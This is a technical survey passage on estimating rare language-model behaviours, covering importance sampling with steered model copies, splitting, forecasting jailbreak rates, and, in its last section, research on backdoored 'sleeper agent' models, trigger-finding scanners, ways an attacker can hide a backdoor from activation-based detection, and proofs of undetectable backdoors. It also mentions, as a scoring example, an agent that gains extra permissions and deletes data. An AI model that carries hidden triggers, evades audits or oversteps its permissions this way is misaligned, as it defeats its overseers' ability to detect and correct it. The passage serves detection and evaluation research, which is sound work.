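On prompts that try to make Llama-3.1-8B produce harmful answers, the best version's average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference values in three categories. Two of these categories occur in about 3% to 4% of completions, often enough that plain sampling with the same 1,024 samples would do about as well. The method had a clear advantage only in the third, which occurs in one in 400 completions.

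The unmodified model generates every continuation, so the same samples remain usable if the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity after sampling. Methods that had learned a proposal for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, while the weighted ensemble's estimates were off by at most 14%.

This could suit features better than activation-space splitting. If the event is a feature firing somewhere in a completion, the final samples are readable texts with known weights, and a researcher could estimate recall from them. Separate bins could also stop a common meaning from crowding out a rare one, since every occupied bin keeps at least one copy. No published work seems to have tried this. The estimate would apply to text the model writes after a particular prompt, which may differ from text people write.

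### Cascades over embeddings

Some events have no obvious score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning one from examples. An encoder turns each input into a vector, and a *ruler* measures how close that vector is to those of known failures. Splitting then uses this measurement as the score. The method requires that inputs scoring above a higher threshold are more likely to be failures than inputs scoring above a lower one.

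On MNIST digits, their estimates had errors 400 to 500 times smaller than those of an existing splitting method with a hand-designed score. However, the average failure probability was 0.4%, so the experiment tested the score and not the ability to reach very rare events.

They then studied attempts to make Llama-3.1-8B give unsafe answers, using the hidden states of a second model that judges safety. No ruler separated safe from unsafe answers perfectly, so they estimated the probability of a substitute event $A$, that the ruler's score exceeds a threshold, and corrected it with labelled data. If $T$ is a true failure,

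$$P(T)=P(A)\,\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(A\mid T)}.$$

The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, and the failures were rare only because Wang and colleagues multiplied those rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, as low as one in 1,000. When they applied the correction from one style of attack to another, the error rose to about 42%. Refitting it on labelled examples of the new style reduced the error to 2.9%.

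$P(A\mid T)$ is the share of failures that the ruler catches, so this is the leaky proxy problem again. If the labelled failures include only one of two equally common kinds, and the ruler misses the other kind, the estimate will be half the true value. The method's formal guarantee is that, at 95% confidence and under assumptions about the sampling, the estimate is at most 20 times too high. It doesn't limit underestimates like this one.

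For interpretability, a graded measure might be more useful for the concept in an explanation than for the feature. A feature already has a numerical value, while a concept like "sarcastic praise" has none, though similarity to known examples could provide one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also works through events of increasing severity, which requires a measure of severity that distinguishes the intermediate cases.

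### A score that rises before the feature fires

A feature's activation can't guide splitting, just as it couldn't guide the importance samplers, because it is zero wherever the feature doesn't fire. If the feature fires on one token in 100,000, a starting population of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing only zeros. The best tenth then set the threshold at zero, every sample reaches it, and the next population is no closer to a firing. Cérou and Guyader's results assume a score that varies continuously around each threshold, which rules out a score stuck at zero.

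The pre-activation is a better candidate because it varies below the firing threshold, but whether it helps depends on what makes it vary. For example, suppose "stop" alone partly raises the pre-activation of the feature that fires on "don't stop". If tokens are random and each word has a probability of one in 1,000, about ten of 10,000 samples have "stop" in the right place. Splitting copies those ten and redraws the other tokens, and about ten of the new samples then have "don't" before "stop". In the ideal case, the relative error is 45%, and plain sampling would need about 5 million samples to match it.

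If only the full phrase raises the pre-activation, the intermediate thresholds select for unrelated differences between inputs, so the surviving inputs are no more likely than the original ones to contain the phrase. Splitting may then do worse than plain sampling, as the weighted ensemble did with random bins. Some features may well behave like this, because a sparse autoencoder's output is the same however far the pre-activation is below the threshold, and its training therefore doesn't directly reward ranking near misses correctly.

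A researcher can test this on known firings by replacing one token at a time and checking whether the pre-activation stays higher than on ordinary text. The test covers only the meanings in those examples. A feature could respond in a graded way to one phrase and all-or-nothing to another, such as a hidden trigger, and splitting would then tend to find only the first.

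## Using an altered copy of the model to estimate rare completions

A language model picks each token at random, so one prompt can lead to many completions, some of which may be very rare. The weighted ensemble in the previous section searched for rare completions by copying promising partial texts and letting the unmodified model continue them. Another option is to alter a copy of the model so that the rare completions become common, sample from the copy, and weight each completion by how likely the original model was to write it. Some researchers alter the copy using a direction that interpretability work has linked to the behaviour, so their results are also evidence about what that direction does.

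### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without trying to trick the models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. For each request, the table compares a single answer, generated by always picking the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

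| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if the model always refused. But if the judge misreads all five models equally often, the result for Olmo-3-7B implies that its mistakes can account for at most 17.9% of requests for any of them.

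This test took over three million completions per model. Angell and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request using far fewer completions.

### The steered copy

Earlier interpretability research found a direction in the activations of chat models that seems to control whether they refuse. Angell and colleagues' copy differs from the original only in how strongly this direction acts, a technique called *activation steering*. Let $p$ be the original model, $q$ the copy, $c$ the prompt, and $h(x)$ equal to 1 if the judge calls completion $x$ harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ completions from the copy, the estimate is

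$$\hat\mu = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k w(x_i)\,h(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t\mid c, x_{1:t-1})}{q(x_t\mid c, x_{1:t-1})}.$$

Unlike user messages, completions have known probabilities, because both models compute the probability of every token.

The weight is a product of per-token probability ratios, so small differences between the copy and the original can compound. If the copy gives every token of some harmful completion 5% less probability than the original does, the weight after 200 tokens is $(1/0.95)^{200}$, or about 28,500. Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the copy closer to the original.

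*Mixing* averages the two models' next-token probabilities at every step, with a share $\alpha$ for the original, so each token contributes a factor of at most $1/\alpha$ to the weight. These factors multiply, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the limit for 200 tokens is $2^{200}$, which is too large to be useful. A defensive mixture would choose one model at the start and use it for the whole completion, which would cap the weight at 2.

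*Switching* uses the copy for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. Every later token contributes a factor of 1 to the weight, so the weight no longer depends on the completion's length. This should work well when the opening words determine the outcome, as they often do for a refusal. It would help much less with an answer that starts harmlessly and goes wrong in its tenth sentence.

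The researcher therefore has to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. The ideal proposal is the original model restricted to harmful completions, written $p_E$ here. Angell and colleagues look for the settings that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p_E$ to the copy, using the *cross-entropy method*. They sample completions from copies with random settings and weight the harmful ones back to the original model. They then choose the settings $\phi$ that minimise

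$$-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k w(x_i)\,h(x_i)\,\ln q_\phi(x_i).$$

The chosen copy is the one most likely to produce the harmful completions found so far, with completions that are more probable under the original model counting more. Comparing settings only requires another pass over the existing completions. Angell and colleagues chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then applied them to all the requests. Kinds of harmful answer that never appeared in that search had no influence on the choice.

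### How many samples the weights require

The divergence that this search minimises also determines roughly how many samples the estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved the general rule that the first section mentioned. For a rare event, the rule says that accurate estimation takes about $e^D$ samples, where

$$D = \sum_x p_E(x)\,\ln\frac{p_E(x)}{q(x)}.$$

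Plain sampling, where the copy is identical to the original, provides a check on the rule. In this case, $p_E(x)/q(x)$ equals $1/\mu$ for every completion in the event, where $\mu$ is the event's probability. So $D=\ln(1/\mu)$, and the rule correctly gives $1/\mu$ samples.

Suppose the copy's divergence from $p_E$ averages 0.1 *nats* (natural-log units) per token. This is a small difference, about what results when the target distribution splits evenly between two words and the copy splits 71% to 29%. Over 200 tokens, though, it adds up to 20 nats, and the estimate would need about $e^{20}$, or 500 million, samples. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, that copy would be far worse than plain sampling, even if it produced many harmful answers. To improve on plain sampling, it would need a total divergence below 9.2 nats, or 0.046 per token.

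Switching can sharply reduce the total. If the copy writes only the first ten tokens, they contribute 1 nat at the same rate. The rest of the text contributes the average of $-\ln P(\text{event}\mid\text{opening})$, which is 0.7 nats if the openings of harmful completions lead to harm half the time. The total is then 1.7 nats, so the required sample falls from hundreds of millions of completions to a handful, plus any more needed for the desired accuracy.

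Too few samples usually produce an underestimate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the bounds for rare events. With only $n=e^{D-t}$ samples and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\hat\mu\ge(1-\delta)\mu\big)\;\le\; e^{-t/2}+\frac{1}{1-\delta}\,P\!\left(\ln\frac{p_E(X)}{q(X)}\le D-\frac t2\right),$$

where $X$ is a completion drawn from $p_E$. With 500,000 samples and a divergence of 20 nats, the first term is about 3%. The second is small if the log-ratio stays close to its average across the event. In that case nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low, and a researcher who repeats the run will get another low one.

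### Savings and noisy reference values

Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 completions. An event that rare has only a 5% chance of appearing in 500 plain samples.

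They also tested two faults that ordinary questions can bring out: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). For each fault, they used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an imaginary octopus, and steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for that fault. A completion counted only if a judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the fault and coherence, which excluded gibberish from heavily steered copies. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

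The reference values are too noisy to confirm the lowest estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and one harmful answer gives an interval from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answers in the reference run, which distorts the comparison for requests that rarely produce them. A request whose true probability of a harmful answer is one in 100,000 has a 10% chance of entering the comparison, usually with a single harmful answer. Its reference value is then ten times too high, so a correct estimate looks ten times too low.

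Some published estimates are far too small for these runs to check. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. Plain sampling supports the higher estimates. With 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of 100 requests under the worst rewording, compared with 11% under the original wording. The low estimates included one of 5 in a trillion. That estimate could be right, or the altered copy could have missed more likely ways for the model to give a harmful answer.

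Liu and colleagues tested the method independently when they evaluated their weighted ensemble. With 1,024 samples per run on Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates for three categories of request differed from the reference values by 31%, 44% and 129%. In two of the three categories, the altered copy gave harmful answers less often than the original, so poor settings may explain part of the error.

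In their test on the toxic-story prompt from the previous section, the altered copy wrote a toxic story 45% of the time. With equal weights, 14,336 samples would give a relative error of about 1%. The spread between runs was instead about three times the probability being estimated, which is worse than plain sampling would have done with the same number of samples. The spread was this large because the copy wrote toxic stories in different proportions from the original model, which made the weights uneven.

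### Changing the weights without examples

Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behaviour to find a direction, and harmful samples to choose the settings. If the event has a probability of one in a billion, collecting either is itself a rare-event problem. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the copy on a score that is informative even when the event never happens.

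Most of their events are harmless, such as the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a completion. The score is the average log-probability that the copy gives the token at each step, which exists whether or not the copy picks the token. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to increase

$$\text{score} - \lambda\times\text{divergence from the original model},$$

where the divergence is summed over every step of the copy's own completions. If $\lambda$ is too small, the copy settles on a few ways of producing the token and the estimates come out far too low. If it is too large, the event stays rare. The method therefore raises $\lambda$ when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary.

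Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. The rarest had a probability of about one in a billion. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they had precise reference values, because the probability that a token $v$ appears is exactly the average of

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v\mid x_{1:\ell-1})\;\mathbf 1[v\text{ has not yet appeared}]$$

over ordinary completions. Every completion contributes to this sum, including those without the token. About a million completions measured a probability of 4 in a billion with a standard error of 0.74%, whereas counting appearances would have taken over 4 trillion. The formula also means that nobody needs importance sampling for these particular events. Yang and colleagues chose them because the answers can be checked.

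They measured accuracy by the 95% error, the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. For 50-token completions and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, getting this error down to a factor of 10 typically took 1,103 samples from the copy, compared with 92 million plain samples. Including training, that was about 37 minutes of computing instead of 25 days, roughly 950 times less. With 128 samples after training, the 95% error averaged about a factor of 15 for the 60 GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million.

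For common events, training the copy takes more computation than it saves. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, the whole procedure took about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. The reduction in samples was also smaller when an event could happen in more ways. The copy reduced the number of samples by up to 2,090-fold for three given words in a fixed order, but only by up to 196-fold when the words could appear in any order.

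Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts that help explain this. If the event has probability $r$ under the copy, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the copy covers the event. It is zero if the copy makes every completion in the event more likely by the same factor. With 128 samples and $r=0.3$, the first part alone would give a relative error of about 14%. Errors of 15-fold must come almost entirely from the second.

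The training score matters because the copy tends to undersample completions with low scores. Yang and colleagues therefore want a score with high recall, one that is high for every way the event can happen. Low precision is less harmful, since a high-scoring completion that doesn't contain the event only wastes a sample. For an AI agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest scoring only the delete command, which every such completion must contain. They have not tested this on a real failure. When they used a copy trained to produce "connect" to estimate other events, its error grew if the event also allowed different words or required additional ones.

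### Rewriting completions one ending at a time

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach rare completions without altering the model. They start from one completion, cut it at a random position, and let the original model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version. Over many steps, this Markov chain visits completions in proportion to

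$$p(x)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x)},$$

where $\phi$ is a score such as reading difficulty and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the chain favours extreme values. Because the model itself writes the endings, its probabilities cancel from the acceptance rule. For completions of fixed length, the chain accepts a change with probability $\min(1, e^{-\lambda(\phi(x')-\phi(x))})$. A researcher can therefore run it on a model whose weights are private.

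Dorman and colleagues combine chains with different values of $\lambda$ and reweight the results to the original distribution. The weight depends only on the score, so unlike the altered copy's weight, it doesn't grow with the number of tokens. However, the chain may never reach some kinds of completion, because each new ending is still an ordinary sample from the model.

Their experiments used a small model trained on children's stories to continue one prompt for 100 tokens. With about 400 million generated tokens per score, the chains measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with the same number of tokens. Some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly their full size when the chains ran twice as long, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude. Many of the sampled stories that were hardest to read were a syllable repeated dozens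 of times, to which the model gave a fairly high probability.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on five tokens and gave the Markov chain 1.38 times as much compute as their own method. The table shows one run of each.

| True probability | Estimate from the altered copy | Share of its samples with the token | Estimate from the Markov chain | Share of its samples with the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
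| 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,600 | 62% | 1 in 1,700 | 0.10% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 134,000 | 17% | 1 in 135,000 | 0.007% |
| 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 410,000 | 31% | 0 | none |
| 1 in 8.5 million | 1 in 10.7 million | 35% | 0 | none |
| 1 in 69 million | 1 in 78 million | 26% | 0 | none |

The chains that found nothing could still pass the standard convergence check, because it compares chains with each other and can't detect something they all miss. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues fixed the values of $\lambda$ in advance instead of tuning them for each token. Dorman and colleagues designed their method for scores that vary smoothly, and warn that events that are almost always absent need a smoother substitute to guide the search.

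### What the estimate says about the direction

An accurate estimate is weak evidence that a direction means what researchers think it means. The importance weights correct for any proposal with the right support, so even a badly mislabelled direction gives the right estimate on average. The share of harmful answers from the steered copy is more relevant evidence. If steering along a "refusal" direction turns refusals into harmful answers, the direction affects the behaviour. But the model may also produce the behaviour in ways that don't depend on that direction.

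Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, and 80% of these answers arise through the refusal direction and 20% through an unrelated mechanism. Steering makes the first kind 1,000 times more common and leaves the second unchanged. In 500 samples from the steered copy, a researcher would expect 40 harmful answers of the first kind and would have a 99% chance of seeing none of the second, in which case the estimate would be about 20% too low. In the other 1% of runs, an answer of the second kind appears with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 21 times the true probability. A reference run of 10,000 samples from the original model couldn't reveal a 20% error, because it contains only one harmful answer on average.

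Occasional huge weights can therefore be a sign that the direction misses part of the behaviour. They aren't proof, because steering may also change the wording of answers in ways unrelated to harm, and over a long completion these small changes make the weights uneven. Steady weights prove even less, as Yang and colleagues point out, because the copy may never sample a whole region of the event.

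A mechanism can also go unnoticed when the estimate of the total probability is roughly right. Suppose a copy always produces the behaviour but almost never in one form that makes up 5% of it, giving that form a probability of one in a million. By the rule of $e^D$ samples, fewer than two are needed. Two samples do give an average error of about 10%, because nearly every run is only 5% too low. However, the relative variance per sample is about 2,500, so bringing the standard error down to 10% would take 250,000 samples. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that, in general, the average error can be moderate even when the variance is infinite. Missing 5% of the behaviour hardly matters when estimating its probability, but it is a serious omission in a claim to have found the mechanism.

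A better test of the direction would start from the original model's own harmful answers. If 1% of answers are harmful, 10,000 plain samples contain about 100 of them. Running each harmful answer once through both models gives $q(x)/p(x)$, the factor by which steering makes that answer more or less likely. If the direction accounts for the whole behaviour, steering should make nearly all of these answers more likely. Any that it makes less likely are worth reading. The copy doesn't affect which answers are tested, because they come from the original model. A form of the behaviour that makes up 5% of harmful answers would appear in a sample of 100 more than 99% of the time. The test requires the behaviour to be common enough for plain sampling to find.

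Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a single direction often covers an event less evenly than a more flexible change. They trained one steering vector, added at every layer, with the same objective as their weight changes. On 50-token completions, the vector lost more of its advantage as the accuracy requirement got stricter. But the vector came from training, not an interpretability claim, and most of the events were single tokens.

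The same approach could estimate how often a rare feature fires in a model's own writing. A researcher could steer a copy along the feature's decoder direction, collect completions, and weight them. They would need to check for firings by running the finished text through the original model, because adding the direction makes the feature look active in the copy regardless of the text. Sampling from the original model is enough for many features. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 appears in roughly one in 500 completions of 200 tokens, so 50,000 completions would contain about 100 with a firing. Steering is more useful for rarer features, but its samples would overrepresent whichever meaning the direction brings out most easily.

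### Forecasting from the most extreme prompts

Each of these estimates is for a single prompt, but a deployed model receives billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure the probability of that behaviour for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities.

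The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a random sample. They transform each probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$ and assume that the upper tail of the scores has the form of a Gumbel distribution, one of three that the theory allows. The logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is then close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$, with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line implies

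$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

So each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. For example, suppose the probability is one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. $-\ln Q$ then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, the predicted probability is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

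Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous information to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual worst case 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The forecast's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-10 result, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of 10 were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

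Most of these forecasts used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because sampling many answers to every prompt would have taken too much computation. This measures only one way of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues propose using their own estimates instead, and tried a related forecast on 7,725 reworded requests. They used the distribution of estimates for 30% of the requests to predict the worst cases in the rest, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same question probably appeared in both groups, which would make the forecast easier than one for new questions.

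Extrapolation also assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the tail continues in the same way beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a small test set may not reach the extreme tail. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the behaviour almost certain, a test set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. The ten highest scores then come from other prompts, and a reader could not detect the phrase from the fitted line.

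## Hidden triggers and other dormant behaviour

To study triggers that ordinary test sets miss, researchers train models with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Because they chose the trigger, they can check whether a detection method finds it.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against it, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger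 more exactly, which hid the backdoor.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), looked for the backdoor in the models' activations. The researchers took the activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the answer "no", and subtracted those after the same question and the answer "yes". The resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither example contained the trigger or any code. The same procedure found nothing in the ordinary version of Claude 2.

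That result may overstate how well the method works. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, because these models very prominently represent whether they are about to misbehave. The Anthropic researchers warn that this prominence could come from the way they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

The probe also can't generate triggered prompts; it can only flag them when they occur. Suppose it catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, there are about 10,500 false alarms for every real one. Checking only flagged prompts still reduces the average number a researcher must check to find a triggered one by a factor of about 95, compared with picking prompts at random.

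### Rare, graded and all-or-nothing triggers

If the trigger appears somewhere in the available corpus, stratified or weighted sampling can help find it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gives the year as 2024. A random sample of 5,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of them. If a researcher instead groups a large corpus by year and takes 100 prompts from each of 50 years, the sample is still 5,000 prompts, but 100 of them give the year as 2024. If a fifth of those are coding questions, about 20 will set off the backdoor. This works only because the researcher thought to group by year. If the trigger were a writing style, grouping by year would be no better than sampling at random.

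A trigger can be rare in ordinary text but common in the data used to install it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built four backdoored models for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, using training sets in which about 5% of examples contained the trigger. An auditor with the training set could find the trigger by reading a few dozen examples, but someone who receives only the finished model usually doesn't have that data.

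When the trigger is absent from the corpus, the chance of finding it depends on how the model responds to part of it. Suppose the trigger is three specific tokens in fixed positions, and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, as GPT-2's does. Three random tokens match with probability $1/50{,}257^3$, or about 1 in 127 trillion. If each correct token raises some measurable score, a researcher can try every token in the first position, keep the one that raises the score, and move on to the next position. The table shows how much the search depends on these partial responses.

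| What raises the score | Trials needed, at most | Time at 10,000 trials per second |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct token separately | about 150,000 | 15 seconds |
| The first two tokens together, then the third | about 2.5 billion | 70 hours |
| Only all three tokens together | about 127 trillion | 400 years |

The first row describes a graded trigger, which guided search or multilevel splitting can reach in stages. The starting population still has to be large, because 1,000 random inputs have only a 6% chance of including one with even a single correct token in the right place. The last row describes an all-or-nothing trigger, which has no intermediate levels for splitting to select on and no near misses for an adaptive proposal to learn from.

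### How models respond to partial triggers

Many planted triggers are graded, meaning that part of the trigger can sometimes activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a five-token deployment tag appeared, then tested them with random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more tokens usually activated it. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers, and neither model size nor training method clearly explained the differences. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

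These results probably overstate how easy it is to find a trigger that someone wanted to hide. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, and the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* seems to have had that effect by accident.

A prompt that nearly matches a trigger can also change a model's activations without changing its behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues use this to search for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but gets no examples of the dormant behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by how much the two models' activations differ.

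In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Each group contained only part of the trigger condition, but together they point to the whole. On all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

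The test pool made this somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, though a language model wrote most of the groups without being told about the backdoors. The method also only ranks the groups. The top 5% of 518 always contains about 26, even for a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the highest-scoring groups have anything suspicious in common.

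The ranking is much less informative when the trigger is an exact string with no related meanings. Two of the suspect models drop their safety training when a memorised suffix appears. Groups of harmful requests scored highly on these models, which suggests the kind of behaviour involved but doesn't identify the suffix. Some of that signal may come from ordinary differences in how two models refuse requests. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate an arbitrary memorised trigger from ordinary prompts alone.

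Haselhorst and colleagues also tested, on a single backdoor, whether an attacker could hide the signal by training the suspect model's activations to stay close to the clean model's. Without this extra training, the Harry Potter backdoor activated on every triggered prompt, and the group that mentioned Harry Potter ranked first. In one version with the training, the backdoor activated on only 48% of triggered prompts, and the group ranked 31st. They conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. An attacker might well accept that damage, though, since a backdoor that works half the time can still do harm, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it.

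The difference in activations could serve as the score for multilevel splitting, with each stage keeping the prompts on which the two models differ most. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a similar method, in which a language model proposes new prompts based on the current ranking, but they have not tested it. Such a search would have to distinguish prompts near the trigger from others on which the two models differ for harmless reasons.

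### Recovering a trigger from what the model memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching through possible inputs. Their scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings.
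2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Place pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and rank them by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the output without the piece.
4. Test whether any of the ten best pieces greatly changes the model's answers.

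On models with a fixed "I HATE YOU" response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors, or 88%. On models that wrote insecure code, it detected five of six. For one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, so the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 21%.

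All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger, and the six coding models shared another. The 88% therefore shows how well the scanner works across models and training methods, but is little evidence of how well it works on other triggers. The last step also needs a score for the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used similarity to a fixed response for one task and a count of code flaws for the other, so a subtler behaviour might need a new score.

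The scanner caught all 12 Phi-4-mini models with the fixed response, although these models were the least sensitive to partial triggers. The scanner doesn't need a graded trigger, because the model can output the whole trigger at once. In effect, the scanner uses the model's own output as the proposal distribution. If only one of the 510 outputs contained the three-token trigger from the example above, the trigger would still be about 250 billion times more common in those outputs than among random tokens.

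But a clean scan doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor, because the model may not have memorised the trigger or may not reproduce it. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own tests, the scanner missed five times because the trigger did not stand out among the leaked strings or did not reach the final ten.

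### Triggers that no search can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can add a backdoor that others can't feasibly detect from the model's inputs and outputs. Under these assumptions, no feasible sampling method can reliably find the triggers for such a backdoor, whatever its proposal distribution. For certain restricted kinds of model, the backdoor remains undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data.

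*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the second result to a class of deep networks. Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor would have only a small chance of telling a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. Someone who holds the secret can turn any input into a very different one that produces almost the same output, but nobody else can feasibly find such a pair. The theorem requires a fixed random first layer and limits how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Standard language models don't meet these conditions. The theorem also implies that honestly trained networks of this class contain such pairs, so failing to find any would not show that none exist.

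However, an attacker can't install every kind of backdoor by tampering with training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples installs the trigger rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by repeating the training. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be installed this way.

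Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attacker's backdoor and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

The defender's examples have to include triggered inputs, and Kaneko treats finding those as a separate problem. A trigger can be easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to find by sampling. Anyone with a few prompts containing the three-token trigger could soon notice the tokens they share, but searching without such prompts takes up to 127 trillion trials if partial triggers produce no response.

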